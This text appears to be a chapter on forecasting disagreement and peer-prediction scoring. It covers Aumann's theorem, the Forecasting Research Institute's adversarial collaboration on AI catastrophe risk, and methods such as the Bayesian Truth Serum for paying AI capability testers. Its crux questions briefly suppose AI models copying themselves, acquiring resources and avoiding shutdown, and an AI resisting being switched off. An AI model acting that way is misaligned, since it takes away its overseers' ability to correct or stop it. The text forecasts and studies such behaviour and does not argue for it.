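Aumann's proof covers every case of this kind. Let S be the set of possibilities that common knowledge has not ruled out (versions 1 and 2 at the end of the example). Anna's information divides S into parts. If her forecast a is common knowledge, she would make the same forecast in every part. Her probability of a pass given S is an average over the parts, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, Ben's probability of a pass given S is his forecast b. Both calculate this probability from the same prior, so a = b. If their priors differed, a and b could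 differ.

Cowen and Hanson explain the intuition in a passage that Econlib quotes: somebody's opinion is a powerful summary of everything she knows. However, one exchange of opinions may not be enough to reach agreement. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start by thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One tosses it and gets heads, the other gets tails, and they forecast heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other has made a single toss, they both move to 1/2. But somebody who had seen three heads and a tail would also say 2/3. If they don't know how many tosses the other has seen, each may give more weight to her own, and they would have to keep exchanging forecasts until they agreed. People who compare forecasts about AI usually have this problem, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

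### Morris and Hanson on different priors

People who respect each other disagree, often openly and for years. Aumann accepted that this might count against the common prior assumption, but he didn't think it was conclusive, because people who disagree might suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning or of ignoring unwelcome evidence.

The economist Stephen Morris set out the case against assuming a common prior in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). On this view, a rational person's probabilities must be consistent with each other and respond properly to evidence, but rationality doesn't determine her prior. Economists allow rational people to want different things, and they could allow them different priors for the same reason. Morris also argued from Aumann's theorem. If a common prior makes open disagreement impossible, and apparently rational people often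 disagree openly, then they probably don't have a common prior.

A defender of the assumption can answer that people's forecasts converge as they share more experience. Suppose Anna starts as if she had already seen one model pass a test and one fail, while Ben starts as if he had seen one pass and nine fail. If they then watch 400 models take the test and 200 pass, they forecast the next pass at 50% and 49%. If they instead watch only four models and two pass, their forecasts are 50% and 21%. The answer therefore works better for weather, where forecasters share a long record, than for the effects of AI systems that nobody has built.

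In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson asked where different priors come from. For example, a coin toss at Ben's birth might have made him a sceptic who gives a probability of 0.2 that a model has some capability, when he would have started at 0.7 if the coin had landed the other way. The toss had nothing to do with the model, so learning the result shouldn't change the probability Ben would have given before he knew it. He can't consistently think that 0.2 would be right after one result and 0.7 after the other.

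Hanson proved that Bayesians who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. To keep a prior that differs from Anna's, Ben therefore has to believe that the source of his prior was connected to the truth in a way that the source of hers was not.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is that Ben can't put aside every belief he started with when he judges his prior. People may also disagree about where priors come from. The argument makes it harder for Ben to say that he simply happens to start at 0.2, but it doesn't show that he and Anna have the same prior. A scorer also needs to know what forecasters believe, whether or not they could defend it.

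### Using conditional forecasts to locate a disagreement

A scorer can learn more about a disagreement by asking what each person would believe if some event happened. Write U for the event that people ultimately care about and C for an earlier event that may bear on it. Let c be a forecaster's probability of C, u₁ her probability of U if C happens, and u₀ her probability of U if it doesn't. Her present forecast of U should then be

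c u₁ + (1 − c) u₀

If C happens, this forecast rises by (1 − c)(u₁ − u₀). If C doesn't happen, it falls by c(u₁ − u₀). Squaring both changes and averaging them gives

expected squared shift = c(1 − c)(u₁ − u₀)²

This is also how much she expects her quadratic score on U to improve once she learns whether C happened. It is small if she is nearly sure about C, or if learning the answer would hardly change her probability for U. It is at most P(U)(1 − P(U)), which it reaches only if the answer would settle U completely.

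Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give two examples in which U is a catastrophe caused by AI:

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present forecast of U | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of C | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast of U if C happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast of U if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected squared shift | 0.0088 | 0.00014 |
| Share of the maximum | 4.7% | 1.4% |
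| Share of the maximum, logarithmic measure | 5.2% | 9.3% |

Rosenberg and colleagues call their measure the value of information. They use a logarithmic version because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The maximum values they publish match the expected gain in the logarithmic score, which is how the last row was calculated. Switching from squared shifts to logarithms changes which forecaster has the more informative question, from the concerned one to the sceptic.

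A second measure, the value of discrimination, describes how much closer two people's forecasts should get once they learn the answer to a related question. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice gives extinction from AI a probability of 1% and Bob gives it 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen (Alice says 1% and Bob says 44%), so they will nearly agree once they find out.

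For a general formula, use c, u₁ and u₀ for the person with the higher forecast of U and c′, u₁′ and u₀′ for the other, and let w be the probability of C that we use to average over the two cases. As long as the higher forecast stays higher,

expected change in the gap = (w − c)(u₁ − u₀) − (w − c′)(u₁′ − u₀′)

If both people give C the same probability and we use it as w, learning about C can widen or narrow the gap, but the expected change is zero. We can expect a question to bring two such people closer together only if they disagree about its answer.

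### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

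The institute chose 22 people for their opposing views. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe.

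Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour. Nearly all would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event it asked about would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. From these and each participant's overall forecast of catastrophe, the organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

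The two groups barely converged. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. To measure its value, Rosenberg and colleagues compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, which makes 121 pairs. These are the forecasts of the median pair, under the names that the report gives them:

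| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities | 31.5% | 15.0% | |
| Catastrophe if it does | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the two possible gaps using a probability of 22.17%, which they got by taking the geometric mean of the pair's odds. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, 1.2 less than the present one. A plain average is slightly different:

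0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7

The reduction is only 1.0 point. The published figure probably comes from applying the 5.35% fall in the logarithmic measure of disagreement to 22.7, which gives 1.2.

The reduction in the gap also depends on whose probability we use. The expected gap is 20.9 points with Blake's 15%, but it stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%, because Yael doesn't expect her own forecast to fall on average and Blake's hardly changes either way.

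More than nine-tenths of the gap between Blake's and Yael's forecasts of catastrophe comes from what they think would follow from each answer to the METR question. If Blake adopted Yael's probability for that question but kept his conditional forecasts, his forecast of catastrophe would still be 0.20%. If he kept his 15% for the METR question and adopted her conditional forecasts, it would be 21.1%.

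Some questions were likely to increase disagreement. One asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. Riley, a concerned participant, thought this had a 20% chance. She would lower her own forecast of catastrophe from 30% to 15% if it happened and raise it to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and would not change her forecast either way. Because Claire thought the good news was so unlikely, if we average their probabilities for it, we should expect Riley's forecast to rise and the gap between them to grow.

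### Whether different priors explain the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups started with different priors and that discussion gave them little new evidence about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. The concerned group more often started from the fact that other species have died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups could summarise each other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

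But different conditional forecasts don't prove different priors. They would if Yael and Blake had the same evidence about everything except C. In practice, each also relies on years of reading and experience that two months of discussion can't fully convey. Like the people tossing coins, they may know each other's probabilities without knowing how much evidence supports them.

They may also have imagined different events when they supposed that C happened. A worried forecaster who is asked to suppose that an AI system resists being shut down may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that technically counts. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with this point. If the two forecasters later saw the same event, they might change their minds by the same amount.

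The sceptics' low forecasts limit how much any question could have moved them on average. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1% or more, because her expected future forecast has to equal her present one. So a small expected shift doesn't show that she is ignoring evidence.

The choice of questions also matters. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute argues that if people disagree a lot, a single question is unlikely to narrow the gap much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are an exception because they disagree just as strongly about the crux itself. Nobody gave forecasts conditional on several cruxes resolving together, so the study can't show how much a series of surprises would narrow the gap between the groups.

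Evidence from after 2030 may also matter more, because much of the disagreement between the two groups is about timing, which questions that resolve by 2030 can only partly address. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar probabilities to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years (30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned). But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

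Some of the conditional forecasts may be unreliable. One question described a scenario in which AI kills people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. In ten-minute forecasts, concerned participants gave a median 37% chance of catastrophe in that case. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below their overall forecast. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their minds much, yet several had lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy attention.

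The most suggestive evidence for different priors concerns whom people trust. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was the question about alignment researchers, in response to whom the median sceptic would not have changed her forecast at all. Each group thinks its own way of forming beliefs is closer to the truth, which resembles the dispute about origins that Hanson said different priors require. However, people could also learn whom to trust from experience, and groups with different experiences would learn different things.

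The study shows fairly well that arguments and near-term questions did not remove the gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from priors. The institute picked people who strongly disagreed, so other forecasters may reach agreement more easily. A scorer would be unwise to assume that these 22 people share a prior.

### Disagreement on a larger panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys of 339 experts. When asked how likely AI is to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

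For questions with numerical answers, experts gave quantiles, so Murphy and colleagues could compare how unsure each expert was with how much the experts differed. The total variance of a group's forecasts is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance of people's means. Suppose Anna expects a benchmark score of 40 and Ben expects 70, each with a standard deviation of 15. The variance within each forecast is 225. Each mean is 15 points from the midpoint, so the variance between them is also 225, and each part makes up half of the total. In the panel, 49% of the variation was within forecasters and 51% was between them.

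We can use this split to work out what a common prior would require, though not to identify where the differences come from. If people share a prior and update correctly, the variance between their means can't exceed, on average, the reduction in variance from each person's own evidence. A shared prior could therefore explain the panel's 51% only if each expert's evidence removed at least half of the prior's uncertainty. That seems a lot for questions about 2030 and 2040. But overconfident experts state ranges that are too narrow, which makes the share of variance between people look larger.

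Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. If experts disagreed mainly because of evidence that comes with their profession, these groups should have differed more. Experts could still have other kinds of private evidence.

### Why only some conditional forecasts can be scored

A forecast of U on the supposition that C happens can be checked only if C happens. Otherwise, nobody observes what would have followed. The sponsor can apply a proper score if C happens and cancel the question if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes that the conditional probability is p but reports q, she then loses

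c(p − q)²

in expected quadratic score, where c is her probability of C. Honesty is still her best choice, but the less likely the condition, the weaker her incentive to be careful. An error of ten percentage points costs 0.0025 if she gives C a 25% chance, and only 0.0001 if she gives it 1%.

The sponsor could instead ask for the probability of C and the probability that C and U both happen. Both questions resolve even if C doesn't happen, and dividing the second answer by the first gives the forecast of U conditional on C. This works poorly when C is unlikely. Someone who answers 1% and 0.01% implies a conditional forecast of 1%, but rounding the second answer to 0.02% would have made it 2%.

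Whichever method the sponsor uses, it can check at most one of a person's two conditional forecasts against an outcome, because C either happens or it doesn't. If the METR question resolves "no", the sponsor can never check Yael's 30.5% or Blake's 0.22%. If it resolves "yes", the sponsor still has to wait until 2100 to learn whether U happened.

The condition in a conditional forecast is sometimes met sooner than forecasters expect. In a 2025 study of biological risk by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected a model to reach that level after 2030, but testing indicated that one already had.

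An expert who learned this should have raised her forecast to about 1.5% immediately, unless something else about the news changed her mind. Her forecast had been low partly because she lacked a fact that someone could tell her. Asking the experts again would show whether they update as they said they would.

Checking the 1.5% itself will take much longer. If the annual chance of such an epidemic were 1.5%, the probability of ten years without one would be 86%, compared with 97% if the annual chance were 0.3%. After ten quiet years, someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 47%.

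## Scoring people against each other when they share a prior

Suppose a government asks Anna, Ben and Carla to find out whether a new model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Each tests the model privately and reports "yes" or "no". The developer then decides not to release the model, so there is never an agreed result to check the reports against. The government can only compare the reports with each other, and the best-known ways of paying for such reports assume that the testers share a prior.

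Suppose Ben and Carla share Anna's prior from the App Store example. They put the probability of the capability at 0.7, and the probability of a "yes" at 0.8 if the capability is present and 0.1 if it is absent. Before testing, each forecasts a 0.59 probability that another tester will get a "yes". That forecast rises to 0.76 if their own test gives a "yes" and falls to 0.34 if it gives a "no".

### Why paying for agreement fails

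The government could pay Anna whenever her verdict matches Ben's. That works with these numbers because after a "yes" she thinks Ben will probably say "yes" too, and after a "no" she thinks he will probably say "no".

Paying for agreement stops working when one verdict is rare. Suppose all three had given the capability a probability of only 0.1. Anna would then expect a "yes" from Ben with probability 0.17 before testing, 0.43 after her own "yes" and 0.12 after a "no". Even after a "yes", she would be more likely to match Ben by saying "no" (57%) than by reporting honestly (43%). The payments would therefore suppress the reports of danger that the government most needs to hear.

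The same problem arises with specialist knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a person recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that others will recognise the species, she scores better by answering "lynx".

### Scoring the forecast that a verdict implies

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve this problem by scoring a forecast instead of a match. Anna reports only her verdict. The scorer works out what somebody with that verdict should expect Ben to say, and applies a proper scoring rule to this forecast once Ben has reported. With the quadratic score, Anna faces these payments:

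| Anna's report | Forecast of Ben's "yes" that it implies | Score if Ben says "yes" | Score if Ben says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| "No" | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

If Anna's test said "yes" and she thinks Ben will be honest, she expects

0.76 × 0.94 + 0.24 × 0.42 = 0.82

from reporting "yes", and 0.64 from reporting "no". If her test said "no", she expects 0.78 from honesty and 0.60 from lying. Both lies cost her (0.76 − 0.34)² = 0.18, because a false verdict makes the scorer use the wrong forecast. Honesty is therefore a truthful equilibrium, meaning that it is each tester's best choice as long as the others are honest.

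The method also works when a "yes" is rare. If the capability had a prior probability of 0.1, a "yes" would imply a forecast of 0.43 and a "no" would imply 0.12. After reaching a "yes" herself, Anna would still think Ben more likely to say "no", but she would expect to lose 0.31², or about 0.10, by hiding her verdict.

The difference can matter even when the rare verdict isn't very rare. In an example from Miller and colleagues, 65% of buyers have a good experience with a product, and a buyer who has a bad one still expects the next buyer to report a good one with probability 0.54. If she were paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she would report a good experience. With the logarithmic score, she expects −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she lies.

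The sponsor can multiply every payment by the same number without changing which report is best, and can use this to encourage effort and counteract bias. If Anna skips her test and says "yes", her expected score is 0.73, compared with 0.80 if she tests the model and reports honestly. If testing costs her $100 worth of time, the sponsor has to pay roughly $1,400 per unit of score to make it worthwhile. If she would privately gain $100 from saying "no", perhaps because developers prefer to hire lenient testers, roughly $560 per unit is enough to outweigh that gain.

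### Where the scorer needs the prior

Anna never reports a probability. The scorer calculates the forecasts of 0.76 and 0.34, which requires knowing the testers' prior.

Suppose a fourth tester, Eva, agrees with the others about how tests behave but gives the capability a probability of only 0.1. After her test comes back "yes", she gives Ben a 0.43 probability of reporting "yes". That is much closer to 0.34 than to 0.76, so reporting "no" improves her expected score by 0.33² − 0.09² = 0.10. The scorer then loses a warning from the tester whom the result surprised most. Conversely, a tester who began at 0.95 would expect a better score from reporting "yes" after a "no" result.

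Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that this assumes the past ratings were honest. If people were honest without the payments, the sponsor hardly needs to pay them, and if they weren't, their ratings are a poor guide to the prior. Past ratings may also mislead in AI evaluations, because a new model may behave quite differently from earlier ones.

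Miller and colleagues also let testers report their priors as well as their verdicts. A tester should report her prior before she sees her result, since afterwards she may unconsciously adjust what she says she believed. This is a step towards methods for private priors, but their version is demanding, because each tester must give a probability for every possible state of the model and for every verdict in each state.

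A shared prior isn't enough if Anna knows something about Ben's test that the scorer doesn't. Suppose her test result is "yes", but she knows that Ben uses an old scaffold on which almost every model fails. She expects him to report "no", so she may report "no" herself. Miller and colleagues compare someone in her position to an employee who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. They recommend asking a separate question about each thing that might affect the other person's report. Here, the sponsor could ask for a verdict on each scaffold.

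### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for a scorer who doesn't know the prior. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The scorer then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Write x̄ⱼ for the share of people who give answer j, yⱼ for one person's prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ for the geometric mean of everybody's predictions. A person who gives answer k receives

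ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The first part, the information score, rewards surprisingly common answers. The second is a logarithmic score for the prediction, with a positive weight α that the sponsor chooses.

Suppose 60% of testers say "yes" and everyone predicted 45%. The information score is

ln(0.60 / 0.45) = +0.29 for "yes"

ln(0.40 / 0.55) = −0.32 for "no"

Each person's prediction scores 0.6 ln(0.45 / 0.60) + 0.4 ln(0.55 / 0.40) = −0.05. With α = 1, the total score is +0.24 for each "yes" and −0.36 for each "no". Since 60% of people answered "yes" and 40% answered "no", the scores add up to zero, as they always do when α = 1.

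Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey about cheating on taxes to explain why an honest answer should be surprisingly common. Cheats think cheating is more common than honest taxpayers do. A cheat therefore expects the average prediction, which includes the honest taxpayers' lower guesses, to be too low.

Anna can reason in the same way. After a "yes", she expects 76% of a large group to say "yes". She knows that people whose tests said "no" will predict only 34%, so she expects the average prediction to fall short. The full calculation for a large group with her prior is:

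| | Share who say "yes" | Mean prediction for "yes" and "no" | Information score for "yes" | Information score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 80% | 65%, 29% | +0.21 | −0.38 |
| Model lacks it | 10% | 37%, 60% | −1.30 | +0.41 |

(Geometric means don't have to add up to 100%.) If Anna's honest answer is "yes", she gives the top row a probability of 0.95 and expects to score +0.13 by saying "yes" and −0.34 by saying "no". If her honest answer is "no", she expects +0.14 by saying "no" and −0.79 by saying "yes".

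The scorer never uses 0.7, 0.8 or 0.1, because people's predictions take the place of the prior. But the testers still have to share one. Weaver and Prelec note that, strictly speaking, everyone who gives the same answer must also make the same prediction, and that real respondents don't. If everyone else has Anna's prior and Eva knows it, she thinks they have overestimated how often tests will come out "yes". So after her own "yes", she expects a higher score for reporting "no" (+0.04) than for reporting "yes" (−0.59).

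The proof also needs a large group, so that no single answer noticeably changes the averages. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) assumes infinitely many respondents. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Witkowski and Parkes say honesty is an equilibrium only if the group is large enough, while Weaver and Prelec say it has the best expected score even in very small groups. Few governments could find a hundred independent teams to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a method with a proof for small groups is safer.

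### A version for three people

Witkowski and Parkes provide such a proof for their Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which works for three or more people and questions with two possible answers. Each person again reports a verdict and a prediction. To score Anna, the scorer starts with y, the probability Ben gives that another tester will say "yes". Let δ be the smaller of y and 1 − y. The scorer raises Ben's prediction to y + δ if Anna said "yes" and lowers it to y − δ if she said "no". Anna's total is the quadratic score of this adjusted prediction plus the quadratic score of her own prediction, both measured against Carla's verdict.

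Ben's prediction takes account of only his own test. If Anna knew his verdict as well as hers, she would forecast Carla's "yes" at a higher probability than he does after her own "yes", and at a lower one after a "no":

| Ben's prediction | Anna's verdict | Her forecast for Carla if she knew Ben's verdict | Raised prediction | Lowered prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | "Yes" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
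| 0.76 | "No" | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.34 | "Yes" | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0.34 | "No" | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Raising and lowering the prediction by the same amount puts Ben's number exactly halfway between the two results. Anna's forecast is therefore closer to the raised prediction if it is above Ben's number, and closer to the lowered one if it is below. Because the quadratic score penalises squared distance, honesty is best for Anna whatever Ben's verdict was, even if she doesn't know it. The scorer doesn't need to know the prior.

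The argument fails if Anna and Ben have different priors, because her forecast might then be below his even after a "yes". This happens to Eva. After her own "yes", she would put the probability of a "yes" from Carla at 0.71 if Ben had said "yes" and at 0.22 if he had said "no". Both forecasts are below Ben's, so she again does better by hiding her result.

### When everyone gives the same answer

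A truthful equilibrium is only one of the ways in which testers can settle into a pattern that none of them wants to leave. Suppose they all say "yes" without running any tests. Under Miller and colleagues' method, Anna then receives 0.94 for saying "yes" and would get 0.56 for saying "no", so she has no reason to break ranks. The reports tell the sponsor nothing, yet they pay more than honesty:

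| What all testers do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 0.94 |
| Always say "no" | 0.88 |
| Report honestly | 0.80 |
| Report the opposite of their verdicts | 0.79 |

All four patterns are equilibria. The first two also spare the testers the work of testing, which makes them more tempting than their scores alone would make them.

The Robust version is vulnerable too. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone else will, each person receives the maximum score of 2, compared with about 1.60 for honesty. The original Bayesian Truth Serum does better, because Prelec proved that no equilibrium has a higher expected information score than honesty, though others can match it. With α = 1, the average total score is zero whatever people do, so a group that agrees to say "yes" without testing scores as well on average as an honest group and avoids the work.

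Miller and colleagues can also make payments add up to zero by subtracting another tester's score from each tester's own, so that the testers can't all gain from collusion at once. They suggest choosing whom to compare each tester with only after the reports are in, which makes coordination harder.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that a suitable scoring rule and a small change to the method can make the honest equilibrium score strictly higher than every other equilibrium. This result applies when the scorer knows the prior and there are two possible verdicts that are not equally likely beforehand.

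For example, a simple penalty can help. Suppose eleven people test the model, and the scorer deducts 0.2 from Anna's score whenever the other ten all agree. Her own report can't affect the deduction, so honesty is still an equilibrium. Ten honest testers agree only 18% of the time, so Anna averages 0.76 when everyone is honest. If everyone always gives the same answer, the scorer makes the deduction every time, and her score falls to 0.74 for "yes" and 0.68 for "no".

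In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove that when the scorer doesn't know the prior, no payment rule can always make honesty pay strictly more than an equilibrium in which everybody swaps the labels and is otherwise truthful.

To see why, suppose testers of model A have one prior, and testers of model B have the same prior with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Honest testers of A send the same pattern of reports as testers of B who swap their answers, so a scorer who doesn't know the prior must give both groups the same score. Honest testers of B likewise get the same score as testers of A who swap. So if honest testers of A score higher than those who swap, honest testers of B must score lower than those who swap.

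Kong and Schoenebeck respond with the Disagreement Mechanism, which pays each person for agreeing with others but pays the group as a whole for disagreement between people with different information. Testers who collude on one answer earn more of the individual reward but lose more of the group reward. Honest reporting then earns as much as swapping the labels, and strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. The mechanism still requires testers to share a prior.

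Kong and Schoenebeck consider label-swapping unnatural because it takes so much coordination, which seems right for testers who don't know each other. Agreeing to say "no" every time is much easier, especially if the developer also wants to hear "no", so removing that strategy's advantage is the more useful result.

### Experiments with people

People may not respond to these payments as the theory predicts. In 2014, Gao and co-authors tested peer prediction on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Kong and colleagues report that workers paid a flat fee reported truthfully more often than those who received peer-prediction payments. The scorer knew the prior exactly, so a wrong prior can't explain the result. Kong and colleagues suspect that the other equilibria were partly responsible.

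They also point out that the test was hard for peer prediction. Participants only had to repeat a signal they were given, which took almost no effort, and they saw the payments but were not told that honesty was an equilibrium. A flat fee might do worse when honest reporting requires days of work.

Results for the Bayesian Truth Serum are more encouraging. Weaver and Prelec gave people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. Anyone who claimed to know an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken, so the experimenters could check honesty using information that the scoring formula didn't use.

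In their first experiment, 133 people each saw 72 items. With the truth serum, the top-scoring third won $25, and without it, a random third did. In half of the conditions, people also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In the second experiment, 117 people saw 60 items. The truth serum paid 1.5 times the information score for each answer, and the payment for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents. After every item, people with the truth serum saw what each answer paid.

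| Share of items that people claimed to recognise | Neither incentive | Paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Experiment 1, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Experiment 2, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum reduced false claims in both experiments and almost cancelled the temptation to exaggerate. However, the first experiment doesn't show that the formula caused this. Participants never saw their scores during the survey, and the experimenters told them that the method rewards honesty, was invented by an MIT professor and was published in the journal *Science*. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) calls this the "intimidation method" and says that many studies of the Bayesian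 Truth Serum rely on it.

In a third experiment, 27 people saw what they earned after each item, but nobody told them how the payments worked or asked them to be honest. They claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's group without incentives and 13% with the truth serum explained. Their false claims became rarer as the survey went on, so they probably learned from the payments. A tester who judges only one model for one capability could not learn this way.

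The scores also show how much the method depends on most people being honest. When the experimenters paid people only to exaggerate, claiming to know an invented item would have earned an average information score of +0.23, compared with +0.08 for denying it. The formula would have rewarded exaggeration because it had become surprisingly common.

The truth serum also did not correct mistakes that many people shared. Even with it, 54% claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they confused it with "interjection". If a flaw in a popular test misled most evaluators of an AI model in the same way, their honest reports would be wrong too.

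Baillon and colleagues tested a simpler method, which they call peer betting. The sponsor announces the share of people it expects to say "yes". Anyone who says "yes" receives the actual share minus the expected one, and anyone who says "no" receives the expected share minus the actual one. With Anna's prior, the announced share would be 0.59. She would expect to gain 0.76 − 0.59 = 0.17 by reporting a "yes" honestly and 0.59 − 0.34 = 0.25 by reporting a "no". If everybody gives the same answer, the sponsor cancels all the bets, so a group can't profit by always saying "yes".

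In an online experiment, participants could do a tedious task to obtain a signal or just guess. Paying for accuracy raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting produced nearly two-thirds of that increase without using the right answers. In a second study, more participants admitted breaking pandemic health guidelines with peer betting than with a flat fee.

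Peer betting requires people to agree only on the expected proportion of "yes" answers, not on a whole prior. Eva doesn't agree even on that, because after her "yes" she expects a proportion of 0.43, below the announced 0.59. She would therefore bet on "no".

After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for use in science, policy or business, mainly because people find them hard to understand. He also notes that proper scoring still works if the sponsor checks an answer only with some probability. A government that could afford a definitive investigation of only one model in ten could choose those models at random after the reports were in, and pay testers by their accuracy on those models alone. Eva would then have no reason to hide what she found.

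## Before-and-after reports from people with private priors

Under every method that relied on a shared prior, Eva did better by hiding her "yes", because she started out more sceptical than the others. Witkowski and Parkes remove that incentive by asking each evaluator for two reports, one before she tests the model and one after. Neither the scorer nor the other evaluators need to know what anyone believed at the start.

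### Why one report is not enough

Suppose the government asks Anna only for her forecast of Ben's verdict after she has tested the model, and she answers 0.34. As in the App Store example, that answer could come from Anna after a "no" or from someone who had started at 0.06125 and seen a "yes". The scorer needs to know which verdict Anna reached, because it will score Ben's forecasts against that verdict.

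Asking Anna for her prior and the verdict as well doesn't help if she reports everything after her test. After seeing a "no", she could claim that she started at 0.06125 and saw a "yes". The scorer would calculate the same forecast of 0.34 and pay her the same amount, so she would have no reason to prefer the truth.

Before testing, Anna would have forecast 0.59 and the other evaluator 0.14, but after testing both forecast 0.34. To see that their forecasts moved in opposite directions, the scorer needs temporal separation, the ability to collect one report before a person sees her signal and another after it. Witkowski and Parkes give the example of a conference that asks a reviewer's opinion of a paper after she has read the title and abstract, and again after she has read the whole paper. A government could ask for the first forecast before it gives an evaluator access to the model.

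Temporal separation would also make Miller and colleagues' version work with private priors, but each evaluator would have to report a verdict and several probabilities: three if the model has two possible states, and five if it has three. Witkowski and Parkes's method requires each evaluator to report only two numbers.

### The basic method

Anna and Ben each go through the same steps:

1. Before testing, Anna states a probability y that Ben's test will say "yes".
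2. She tests the model.
3. She states a new probability y′, which has to differ from y.
4. The scorer records her verdict as "yes" if y′ is higher than y and as "no" if it is lower.
5. Anna receives R(y, Ben's recorded verdict) + R(y′, Ben's recorded verdict), where R is a strictly proper score.

If there are more than two evaluators, the scorer arranges them in a circle and compares each one with the next.

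Suppose Anna's test says "no" and Ben's says "yes". With the quadratic score, they receive:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before testing | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Forecast after testing | 0.34 | 0.57 |
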